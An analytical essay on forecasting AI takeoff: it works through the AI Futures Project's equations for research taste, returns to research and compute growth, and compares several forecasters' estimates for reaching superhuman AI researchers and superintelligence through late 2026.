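With median inputs, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. Each time software efficiency doubles, AI's taste improves by 19 percent, but further improvements become harder to find, so the same effort would produce about 20 percent less growth. Together, these effects slow software growth by about 4.5 percent with each doubling.

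The project describes this result by the time it takes to double the research speedup, which here means doubling taste. That takes 1/m, or about four, doublings of software. Over those four doublings, the growth rate of software changes by a factor of 2^((m − β)/m). The time needed for each doubling of taste, relative to the one before, is the inverse of that factor:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With the median inputs, b is 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the one before. If the first took six months, the next three would take about 7, 9 and 10.5 months.

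This formula matches the earlier one for returns to research, b = 2^(1/r − 1), when r = m/β. This follows from the fifth equation, in which each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles software efficiency 1/β times. With β at 0.315, that is 3.2 doublings of software, each of which brings 0.248 doublings of taste, so r is about 0.79. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast in effect used r values of 2.77 and 1.56, and Davidson and Houlden's median is 1.2.

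An r of 0.79 doesn't rule out acceleration, because the inputs are very uncertain. The AI Futures Project ran many simulations with inputs drawn at random, and successive doublings got faster in 38 percent of them. In 17 percent, each doubling took less than 70 percent as long as the last, a speedup at least as sharp as in the 2025 forecast. Forethought gives about a 60 percent chance that progress will accelerate, at least at first, but its model measures gains in efficiency rather than taste.

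Doubling taste can at most halve the time to the next doubling, so b stays above 0.5 however large m is. A b close to 0.5 would still give a very fast takeoff. If the first doubling took three months and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of doublings would take less than six months in total.

### Why progress can be fast without a taste-only explosion

A company would normally keep adding chips during takeoff, using some for training, which improves the AI's taste, and some for experiments, which raises throughput. The equations show how much difference this makes when m is only slightly below β.

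Let h be the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) that compute grows each year, and g the number that software efficiency grows. Suppose that training and experiment compute grow at the same rate and that coding is so plentiful that only compute limits throughput. Software growth settles at the rate where the increasing difficulty of research cancels the gains from better taste and more experiments:

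β × g = m × (h + g) + 0.65 × h

Solving for g gives

g = h × (m + 0.65) / (β − m)

With the median inputs, software would eventually gain about 13 OOMs for each OOM of compute. If taste stayed at a fixed human level, the m terms would drop out of the equation and the gain would be only about 2 OOMs. The figure of 13 is very sensitive to β and m because it comes from dividing by the small difference between them, and taste might reach its limit before growth got that high. But it helps explain why many simulations reach artificial superintelligence (ASI) quickly even though taste alone would not have produced an explosion.

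Growing compute also leads the new model to give lower probabilities to both very fast and very slow takeoffs than the 2025 forecast, which held compute fixed. In the 2025 forecast, progress might stall for decades if better software couldn't sustain a takeoff. In the new model, the company eventually gets past such a stall by buying more compute. The new model still gives a 38 percent chance that going from a superhuman coder to ASI takes no longer than the 2025 median. The share of simulations in which taste alone produces acceleration is also 38 percent, but that figure measures something different.

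### From taste to orders of magnitude

The value of m also makes it possible to estimate how much effective compute separates the milestones. The AI Futures Project doesn't publish the distance in this form, so what follows is a reconstruction from its median inputs:

1. The top researcher is 3.1 SDs above the median and has 3.7 times the taste, so each SD multiplies taste by 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.53.
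2. One OOM of effective compute multiplies taste by 10^0.248, or 1.77.
3. That is ln(1.77)/ln(1.53), or about 1.35 SDs per OOM.
4. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is 6.2 SDs above a SAR, so the distance is 6.2/1.35, or about 4.6 OOMs.

Greenblatt's estimate of 1.2 SDs per OOM is close to this. Measuring the gap within one company, he used it to place a SIAR 5.4 OOMs away. That distance differs partly because he starts from an AI slightly below the best human researcher. The agreement on the rate is only mildly reassuring, since both estimates rely on AI's progress through the human range and may share the same errors.

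Converting the distance in OOMs into time requires the company's pace at SAR. Suppose it is adding one OOM of software efficiency every two months when it reaches SAR, and that only taste improves from then on. The 4.6 OOMs would take about 13 months, compared with about 9 at a constant pace, because m is below β and the pace falls by half over the step. With an m of 0.4, the pace would instead rise by about 70 percent, and the company would need only 2.8 OOMs because taste would improve faster. The step would then take a little over 4 months.

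### How the project estimated the taste slope

The AI Futures Project uses the term "taste slope" for the number of SDs by which AI's research taste improves per OOM of effective compute. The project estimated it from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on a variety of metrics. For example, if AI went from the level of the median person to the best of a thousand while effective compute grew by two OOMs, it would have gained 3.1 SDs, or about 1.5 per OOM.

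The project attributes most of the change in its takeoff forecast to this estimate. The 2025 forecast had its own figure for the difference between top and median researchers, and the new model uses a fairly optimistic β, under which ideas get harder to find slowly, so the remaining factor is how quickly taste improves. With β held at 0.315, the 2025 forecast's values of r would require a slope of roughly 2.7 to 4.7 SDs per OOM. That is well above Greenblatt's figures for language models and closer to those he got from Go and brain size.

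Using past metrics assumes that research taste will improve about as quickly as the skills those metrics measure. It could improve more slowly, because research choices are harder to score. But developers have only recently had much reason to train AI for research taste, so easy gains may remain.

If effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, Greenblatt's estimate of the ordinary pace, an m of 0.248 implies that taste doubles about once a year. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured taste in designing experiments directly, by how much compute the AI saves, and found a doubling time of about 14 months until December 2025 and about 3 months since. The 14-month figure fits the model well. The 3-month figure could mean that the slope is steeper than the model assumes, or that effective compute is growing faster than it used to.

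### The August 2026 revisions

In August 2026, Lifland raised his median slope from 2.1 to 2.3 in response to P-Zero Research's results on research taste. Halstead chose 2.69, and Kokotajlo kept his estimate of 3.

The AI Futures Project's update lists these numbers without a unit. They can't be SDs per OOM if the December figures are right. A slope of 2.1 SDs per OOM would make m about 0.39, which is above β, so each doubling would take about 12 percent less time than the last instead of 20 percent more. The numbers would fit if the slope were in SDs per year of progress at the usual pace and a usual year added about 1.6 OOMs of effective compute (2.1/1.35). That is somewhat more than Greenblatt's 1.2 but not implausible.

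Whatever the unit is, m is proportional to the slope times the logarithm of the top-to-median taste ratio, as long as the unit stays the same. This makes it possible to estimate what the revisions imply. The table assumes that all three forecasters use the same unit and Lifland's December value of β:

| Forecaster | Slope | Top-to-median ratio | Implied m | Each doubling of taste, relative to the last | SAR to SIAR |
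|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 20% longer | 4.6 OOMs |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 7% longer | 4.2 OOMs |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 8% shorter | 3.6 OOMs |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 11% shorter | 3.2 OOMs |

If these assumptions hold, the three forecasters' slopes fall on both sides of the threshold between slowing and accelerating progress, even though they differ by less than a third. None is far from the threshold, so the forecasts differ less than the words "explosion" and "no explosion" suggest.

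The other main revision made takeoff slower. In the original model, a software improvement made the company's AI better immediately, but in the new version the company first has to train an AI with the improvement. If researchers find a better algorithm a week after a two-month training run begins, their AI might not benefit from it until the next run. This matters most in the fastest takeoffs, where research taste in the original model could double several times in the time it takes to train one AI.

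In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the new version to study a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it for their own research. They found that a 60-day wait would delay ASI by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because the company trains more than one model on the way to ASI. They are still short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

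### Forecasts from December 2025 to August 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes its model's results alongside the forecasters' own views, which adjust for factors the model omits. With Lifland's December 2025 inputs, the simulations gave a 26 percent chance that ASI would follow an automated coder (AC) within a year, and 43 percent within three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent in his own forecast.

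The larger adjustment, at three years, was mainly for hardware. The model includes growth in chip supply but not the possibility that AI will speed up chip design, chip production or the wider economy. Lifland thought such speedups could allow a slower takeoff to reach ASI within three years even without a taste-only explosion. He also noted that companies with vast amounts of AI labor could choose research that needs less compute.

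Their forecasts for an AC moved earlier at each update:

| Forecaster | December 2025 median | April 2026 median | August 2026 median | August 2026, 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | None | None | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | Mid-2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

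The August dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, for example with no government slowdown. Earlier forecasts were less clear about this assumption, so a small part of the shift might come from the clearer definition.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also changed how the model sets the date of the AC. The model had relied on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of coding task that AI can complete, but nobody knows what time horizon would let a company replace its coders. The update added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's coders.

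For a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI already made coders twice as fast, that an AC would correspond to a 20-fold speedup, and that the speedup minus 1 was doubling every five months. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.2, doublings. This would take 21 months, putting the AC in May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates for the AC, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident.

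### The November 2026 update

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, so AI alone would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

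In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded with much earlier forecasts. All of the forecasters now expected a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50 percent chance of a SAR before 2029.

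The result also went against the model's forecast. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November 2026. In December 2025, the new model forecast a superhuman coder later than the old one did, and the largest single reason was that it predicted less help from AI along the way. That change now looks like an overcorrection if METR's estimate is right.

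The group used several methods to make new forecasts:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in speedup per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
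| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The taste method is the simplest use of the model's equations. Taste, measured in standard deviations (SDs), rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute keeps growing at its recent rate, taste rises by the same number of SDs each month, and one can extend the line until it reaches the top researcher's level. The method leaves out any further acceleration from AI.

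The AI Futures Model gives an earlier date because it includes that acceleration and because, in the median matching simulation, AI already had the taste of a median company researcher in September 2026. The date moved later when the group also required simulations to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, because many that matched in November had been growing too quickly.

Keeping only the simulations that match is a reasonable way to learn from new evidence, but fewer than 4 percent of the simulations matched even with the most bullish inputs, so the February date depends on unusual combinations of inputs. If progress sped up for a reason that the model doesn't represent, this method would still select the inputs that best reproduced the speedup, and forecasts based on those inputs might be wrong. The group looked for explanations of the model's error but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

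Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, proposes that some of the acceleration came from faster growth in experiment compute. METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't explain much of the acceleration, but didn't rule out experiment compute. If experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI, according to a model by Greenblatt. Tadepalli thinks above-trend growth in experiment compute is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. The speedup caused by AI would then be less than 1.7, and the simulations would be matching too high a target.

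Tadepalli also doubts the uplift reported by Anthropic staff, which reached 12 times in informal polls in October 2026. Tadepalli had previously explained METR's result with a smaller figure of 7 times, but now finds even that implausible because it implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its frontier AI. The 98 percent is consistent with the square-root penalty on parallel labor, under which working 7 times as fast is worth as much as having 7², or 49, times as many people. About one in 49 researchers, or 2 percent, could therefore do as much with the AI as the full staff could without it.

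OpenAI asked its researchers about that kind of trade. The median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same square-root rule, that implies researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12 percent. But the question compares frontier AI with an older model that already helped, so the answers understate the total benefit of AI. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is probably higher than the survey implies, though not by much.

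The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks the group moved somewhat too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50 percent, but without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

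## From superhuman AI research to superiority at every cognitive task

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) has to excel only at AI research, while artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to be far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive work. Forecasting ASI therefore requires estimating how much more research it takes to get from SIAR to an AI that also far surpasses people in other professions, such as lawyers and economists.

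### How the 2025 forecast sized the step

Kokotajlo and Lifland compared this step with the one before it, from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a SIAR. They call that distance a jump and divide the new step into two parts:

- A bit less than one jump, because ASI has to surpass the best human by a margin based on a whole field instead of one company.
- About half a jump, because it has to do so in every field.

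The size of the field-wide part depends on where the median AI professional would rank inside a leading company. Suppose that person is as good as the company's worst researcher, who is as far below the company's median as the best researcher is above it. The gap between the field's best and median professionals (the field gap) is then twice the gap between the company's best and median researchers (the company gap). An ASI has to be two field gaps, or four company gaps, above the best human. A SIAR is already two company gaps above the best human, which leaves two more, or one jump. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the median professional is slightly better than the company's worst researcher, so they put the field-wide part at slightly less than one jump.

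Their own figures can also give a much larger number. If the company's median researcher has 3 times the research taste of the world's median, the field-wide part is 0.93 jumps. If the factor is 10, which they consider possible, that part is 1.95 jumps, more than they allow for the whole step.

The forecasters have no data for the half jump. They think an AI that is extremely good at AI research will have many skills that carry over to other work, especially if its developers train it in environments designed to teach general skills.

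The two parts come to about 1.25 jumps, which they raise to 1.5, with an 80 percent interval from 0.3 to 7.5. They say they raised it because they expect r, the returns to research, to increase. They probably mean decrease, since higher returns would make the step easier and they also lower ASI's research speedup because they expect r to fall.

Their median inputs give the human-only years as follows:

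1. One jump multiplies the research stock by 2.25. Going from SAR to SIAR raises it from 15 years to 33.75.
2. Another 1.5 jumps multiply it by 2.25^1.5, or about 3.4, which brings it to 114 years.
3. The company has already done 33.75 of those years, so about 80 remain.

Without the increase from 1.25 to 1.5 jumps, the estimate would be 59 years. The half jump for generality would take only 17 years if the company did it first. With a SIAR making research 250 times as fast, those 17 years of work would take less than four weeks. That is very little time to make a brilliant AI researcher equally brilliant at every other cognitive task, and a single large training run could take longer.

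### From two years to a million

Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives a median of 95 human-only years, with an 80 percent interval from 2.4 to 1,000,000. The median differs from 80 years because the simulation varies several inputs at once, and the median output need not equal the output from the median inputs.

The upper end is so high because the formula raises one uncertain number to the power of another. The growth in research stock per jump depends on how long AI takes to get from the level of the median researcher to SAR. The formula then compounds that growth over an uncertain number of jumps. Using the ends of both 80 percent intervals gives these human-only years from SIAR to ASI:

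| Median researcher to SAR | 0.3 jumps | 1.5 jumps | 7.5 jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8 | 4.4 | 42 |
| 5 years | 9 | 80 | 15,000 |
| 25 years | 480 | 18,000 | 62 billion |

The last figure is more than four times the age of the universe. Few simulations would combine two inputs this extreme, but milder combinations are enough to reach a million years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland say their 90th percentile is probably too high. They add that software progress could conceivably slow dramatically before ASI if training compute didn't grow.

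The high values also make little sense as descriptions of what a company would do. Each jump makes an AI about 10.6 times as good at AI research, so an AI 7.5 jumps beyond SIAR would be nearly 50 million times as good as a SIAR. If an AI were still bad at law after improving that much, the company would surely have trained it on law directly instead of waiting for its research skill to carry over. The interval is best read as evidence that the step might be quick and might stall, with almost no information about how long a stall would last.

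### The same step in the later model

The AI Futures Project's later sequence of milestones splits this step by adding top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is as general as ASI but doesn't surpass the best humans by as much.

The model simulates progress in AI research, not in law or medicine. It assumes an AI becomes a TED-AI when its research taste is a certain number of top-to-median gaps above SAR's. With the model's median inputs, each gap is 3.1 standard deviations, or about 2.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. TED-AI arrives with SAR if the number of gaps is zero and with SIAR if it is two. If it is four, the company needs about 9 more OOMs after SAR to reach TED-AI. A large enough number of gaps can stretch the time from an automated coder (AC) to ASI beyond 6.5 years.

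Research taste is a proxy for skills that may improve at quite different rates, so even knowing the number of gaps precisely wouldn't make the date of TED-AI much more reliable. The AI Futures Project calls the translation "very rough".

On AXRP, Lifland said his median time from AC to TED-AI was about 1.25 years, although his median dates for the two were about three years apart. He has since moved both dates earlier. The two gaps can differ because the distributions have long tails. Suppose an AC is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2032 or 2036, and TED-AI follows one year later with a probability of two thirds and four years later otherwise. The median wait is one year, but the median date for TED-AI is 2034, two years after the median for the AC. Subtracting one published median from another can therefore make takeoff look slower than the forecaster expects.

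In the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, Halstead adjusted the model's results for this period in both directions. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, Halstead capped the time from AC to TED-AI at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. Halstead also set a minimum of six months in a randomly chosen quarter of the simulations to allow for unforeseen delays. These precautions are sensible, but they are judgments about takeoff as a whole and don't measure how well research skill carries over to other tasks.

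### The case that general ability follows quickly

An AI could become good at other professions in two ways. Skills it learned for AI research might help it elsewhere, or it might use its research ability to build training for each new field.

The first is more plausible if the same missing ability keeps AI from doing most jobs. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a disagreement between Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both then at Epoch, over whether agency, roughly the ability to pursue a goal through a long and messy project, is a much harder problem than specialized intelligence. Erdil thought it was and expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform the economy, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. But if agency is the hard part, an AI that can run a whole research program must already have it. That AI might need little more than specialist knowledge to do other jobs,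 so someone who expects SAR to take a long time could reasonably expect the next step to be quick.

The second way is to train a model directly on other kinds of work, which doesn't require any skills to carry over. A company with a SIAR could have thousands of copies of it write practice accounting tasks, devise ways to score them and train a new model on the results. Human researchers already do this for coding, and a SIAR would by definition be far better at it.

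A superhuman AI researcher could also work on general weaknesses in how AI learns. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo named two that he found especially plausible: AI can't keep learning on the job as people do, and it needs far more data than they do. He wasn't sure that AI had to overcome either one to speed up AI research dramatically. If it could do so without overcoming them, he expected the much faster research to solve both soon afterward.

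Patel (2026) argues similarly in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and to compress so much progress into a single year that it will equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. He calls this superintelligence, but it is closer to TED-AI than to ASI because the AI only has to match the experts.

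### Fields where research skill may not be enough

An AI can be a superb AI researcher without having all the abilities other jobs require. For example, an AI with poor vision could still be very good at designing training algorithms but would struggle to check an architect's drawings. The 2025 definition of ASI covers every cognitive task, so the date depends on whichever task AI masters last. Half a jump seems a small allowance for mastering them all. The December 2025 definition is less strict, since an AI can fail at 5 percent of remote jobs and still qualify.

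Other fields also give slower feedback. An AI researcher can test an idea on a small model in hours, while a medical researcher may wait months for the result of one trial. TED-AI and ASI don't have to do laboratory work by hand, but they need the judgment that people develop by doing it or seeing the results. If the relevant data are scarce, a brilliant AI researcher can't create more just by thinking.

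One answer is that human experts also learn from limited data. A doctor sees only a small fraction of all patients, so an AI that learned as efficiently as people do could become an expert from the same amount of experience. Copies of the AI could also pool what they learned, which doctors can do only slowly. This makes TED-AI plausible even where data are scarce, as long as AI researchers can make learning that efficient. The argument is less convincing for ASI, which has to be much better than people who have spent their lives studying the same limited evidence.

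The AI Futures Project's model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, so it doesn't represent this problem. Lifland guesses that modeling data separately would push the forecast for the AC a bit later, and the delay could be greater for jobs that leave fewer written records than coding does.

Some fields may also have little room for improvement over the best human. Second Thoughts observed that computers beat people by an astronomical factor at multiplication but by much less at chess, and suggested that their advantage might keep shrinking as problems became more open-ended. AI has since solved famous problems in research mathematics, so open-endedness alone is less of a barrier than it once seemed. Still, nobody knows how far it is possible to surpass the best human at, say, negotiating a contract. If only a slight improvement is possible, AI could reach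 TED-AI in that field but never ASI.

### Whether AI research is automated first

All of this assumes that AI masters AI research before it masters most other work. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett instead expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully automate research and development (R&D).

Their main reason is that research takes much more than abstract reasoning. They went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only 6 require abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They also had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work requires physical presence or advanced use of computers.

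The list of tasks is better evidence about medicine than about AI research, which involves no tissue samples. AI researchers do need to manage long projects and work with other people, but so do many office workers. The list therefore supports the claim that a SIAR would struggle in other sciences more strongly than the claim that AI will automate AI research late.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that companies have more to gain from automating ordinary work than from automating R&D. They estimate that R&D has driven only about 20 percent of US labor productivity growth since 1988, and that the US spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on R&D labor.

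Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research requires broad abilities, but they expect companies to automate it early anyway. AI companies have strong incentives to do so and easy access to the data, and the work is mostly cognitive. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the EA Forum, adds several reasons:

- The first AI workers may be expensive to run, so companies will use them to replace highly paid people.
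- Small differences in ability matter more in research than in most jobs.
- A researcher's best ideas matter more than the number of bad ones, so an AI can be useful before it is reliable.
- Few regulations require a human to do AI research.

The point about reliability is a stronger argument for using AIs early than for replacing people with them early. If an AI has one brilliant idea for every fifty bad ones, someone with good research taste still has to find the brilliant one.

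The disagreement affects when the upper milestones begin more than how far apart they are. If Erdil and Barnett are right, SAR arrives later, but by then AI can already do most other jobs, so the extra half jump for generality would shrink toward zero. TED-AI might come before SAR.

So far, 2026 has gone more the way Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. Erdil and Barnett argued that automating parts of research, including much of the programming, had brought only marginal benefits. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's AI progress runs at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and that a system like GPT-6 could not automate all white-collar work. AI is thus speeding up AI research a great deal before it can replace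 most office workers. Erdil and Barnett could still be right, because their claim is about full automation, and the last few research tasks may need the same abilities that office jobs do.

The same evidence is some evidence against the view that skills carry over automatically, since models this useful to AI researchers still lack something that ordinary jobs require. It is weaker evidence about whether a SIAR could deliberately train AI for those jobs, because no company has a SIAR to try it with.

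Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives a reason to be cautious about both orders. Forecasters tend to expect AI to next master the tasks most similar to those it can already do. Kokotajlo and Lifland do this when they point out that AI has automated coding faster than most work, and Erdil and Barnett do it when they sort research tasks by whether they suit current reasoning models.

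Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are now closer than their earlier writing suggests. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 debate in which Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, by the end of 2027. That would be a useful test of transfer, because developers can train an AI on many games but not all of them, and it would have to learn the rest for itself.

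## How far the conclusions depend on the gap estimates

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast of a fast takeoff depends heavily on their estimate that human researchers working without AI would need 5 years to get from AI that matches a company's median researcher to AI that matches its best. Their 80 percent interval for this first gap runs from 1 to 25 years, and the gap's length also determines how much work every later gap takes.

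### When each gap takes longer than the last

A short calculation from the forecast's inputs shows whether AI progress would speed up or slow down above the best human:

1. Let M be the research stock when AI matches the median researcher, and S the stock when it matches the best. Crossing the first gap multiplies the stock by S/M, and so does crossing each later one.
2. Each gap therefore takes S/M times as many human-only years as the gap before it.
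3. An AI that is one gap better has 3.25 times the research taste, so it gets through those years 3.25 times as fast.
4. In calendar time, each gap takes (S/M)/3.25 times as long as the one before.

If M is 10 years and the first gap is 5 years, S/M is 1.5 and each gap takes 46 percent as long as the one before. If the first gap is 10 years, each gap takes 62 percent as long as the one before. At 22.5 years, S/M is 3.25 and every gap takes the same time. At 25 years, the top of the interval, each gap takes 8 percent longer than the one before.

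Most of the interval is on the accelerating side. Under the lognormal distribution that Kokotajlo and Lifland use, the first gap exceeds the 22.5-year threshold only about 12 percent of the time. But the threshold is proportional to the research stock, M. If M were 5 years instead of 10, the threshold would be about 11 years, and the first gap would exceed it about a quarter of the time.

The same calculation translates the dispute over returns to research (r) into a dispute about the first gap. The table uses the 3.25-fold gain in taste per gap, not the fivefold gain that gave Kokotajlo and Lifland their r of 4:

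| r | Whose estimate | First gap | SAR to SIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | Implied by the 2025 medians | 5 years | 3.5 months |
| 2 | Davidson, 2022 | 8 years | 7.5 months |
| 1.2 | Davidson, 2025 | 17 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 | Erdil and Barnett ("near or below 1") | 22.5 years or more | 4.8 years or more |

All of these first gaps, up to an r slightly below 1, are inside the 80 percent interval. Someone could accept the 2025 model's structure and stated uncertainty and still agree with Erdil and Barnett that better software alone won't sustain an explosion.

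### Moving the definition of a superintelligent AI researcher

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) must be two gaps above the best human. How much it would matter if the requirement were one or three gaps instead depends on the first gap. The main figures below use the forecast's rule for how the research speedup rises during a step. The figures in parentheses apply that rule to each gap separately.

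| SIAR's distance above the best researcher | First gap of 5 years | First gap of 10 years | First gap of 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gap | 2.1 months | 5.6 months | 2.1 years |
| Two gaps, as in the forecast | 3.5 months (3.1) | 11 months (9) | 6 years (4.3) |
| Three gaps | 4.7 months (3.5) | 18 months (11) | 16 years (6.7) |

Raising the requirement from one gap to three adds less than three months if the first gap takes 5 years, but 14 years if the first gap takes 25 years.

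Part of that 14 years comes from the interpolation rule, which ties the speedup to the share of human-only years completed. Later gaps contain more of those years, so the speedup lags behind the AI's ability. With a first gap of 10 years, an AI that has crossed one of the two gaps to SIAR has completed only a third of the human-only years. The rule gives it a speedup of 55, whereas the forecast's own reasoning about taste implies a speedup of 25 × 3.25, or about 81.

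Treating each gap separately removes most of this inconsistency and makes the choice of definition matter less. The rule also has the odd consequence that a forecaster could shorten takeoff just by naming another milestone halfway between the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and SIAR, because the speedup would then have to reach 81 on time.

If each gap takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, even an unlimited number of gaps takes a finite time. Calculated gap by gap, the total is about 4 months if the first gap takes 5 years, and about 15 months if it takes 10. Returns would fall or research taste would reach its limit long before AI had crossed an unlimited number of gaps, but the calculation shows why people who expect acceleration don't need to worry much about where they put the upper milestones. For people who expect progress to slow down, the definition of those milestones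 can change the forecast by a decade.

### Which estimates matter most

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. With every input at its central value, going from SAR to SIAR takes 3.5 months. The ranges in the top two rows are Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 and 90 percent intervals, and those in the other three rows are illustrative.

| Input | Central value | Range | SAR to SIAR |
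|---|---|---|---|
| First gap, in human-only years | 5 | 1 to 25 | 13 days to 6 years |
| Research speedup from a SAR | 25 | 139 to 8 | 19 days to 11 months |
| Research stock at the median researcher, in years | 10 | 20 to 5 | 2.6 to 5.5 months |
| Gaps between SAR and SIAR | 2 | 1 to 3 | 2.1 to 4.7 months |
| Gain in taste per gap | 3.25 | 6.25 to 2 | 2.4 to 4.9 months |

The first gap can change the answer by a factor of about 170, the speedup by a factor of 17, and the others by a factor of about 2. Better evidence about the top-to-median ratio, for example from a larger survey, would therefore do little to narrow the forecast unless it also helped estimate how quickly AI crosses that gap.

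### Sensitivity in the later model

The AI Futures Project's later model replaces the first gap with the taste slope, the rate at which AI's research taste improves. The time from an automated coder (AC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is more sensitive to this slope than to any other input. Six other inputs can also stretch that time past 6.5 years:

- how many top-to-median gaps above SAR an AI must be to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks
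- how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024
- the ratio between the top and median researchers' taste
- how much a tenfold cut in experiment compute slows research
- how fast research would go with unlimited coding labor
- how good the first AC's research taste is

Some inputs are more uncertain than others. The 90 percent interval for the pace of research with unlimited coding labor runs from 2 to 201 times normal, which is consistent with almost any view about how useful an AC would be. The growth of software efficiency in 2024 has already happened, though people still disagree about how to measure it.

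The headline forecast comes only partly from the simulation, because the forecasters also adjust the results using their own judgment. With Lifland's inputs, the median simulation takes about five years to get from AC to ASI, but his own median estimate is two years.

### The old and new models compared

The new model gives a 38 percent chance of a takeoff as fast as the 2025 median. This figure slightly understates how closely the two models agree, because the chance is probably higher if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as the 2025 forecast assumed. In the new model, takeoff tends to be faster when the superhuman coder arrives earlier. The AI Futures Project found that 35 percent of simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027 accelerate more sharply than the 2025 model did, compared with 17 percent of all simulations.

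The models differ more at the slow end, where growing compute has a very large effect. In the earlier example, a company reaches SAR while adding an order of magnitude (OOM) of software efficiency every two months and is 4.6 OOMs from SIAR. How long it takes to get there depends on β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Lifland's median is 0.315, while METR's simpler model allows values from 0.3 to 1.

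The table shows solutions to the later model's equations for three values of β. They assume that only chips limit the number of experiments and use Lifland's December 2025 medians for everything else. In the last column, compute for training and for experiments grows 2.6-fold each year, which is METR's assumption for total compute until 2029.

| β | Fixed chips | Growing chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.315 | 13 months | 9 months |
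| 0.6 | 8 years | 1.8 years |
| 1 | 280 years | 3.5 years |

If compute is fixed, a high β lengthens a one-year step to almost three centuries, but the same step takes three and a half years if compute grows. The very long waits in the 2025 forecast therefore come largely from holding compute fixed.

All three rows start at the same pace, which makes the bottom one look too fast. If ideas were getting harder to find that quickly, the company would probably have slowed down well before it reached SAR. A shortage of chips or money could also stop compute from growing at this rate. Even so, the AI Futures Project thinks its new model underestimates the chance that takeoff will last less than ten years, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production.

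### When the shape of a curve sets the date

Forecasts of the earlier milestones can also depend on a single assumption. AI 2027's forecast for the superhuman coder extended the trend in METR's time horizons. The forecasters gave about a 40 percent probability that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10 percent less time than the last, with the first taking 4.5 months.

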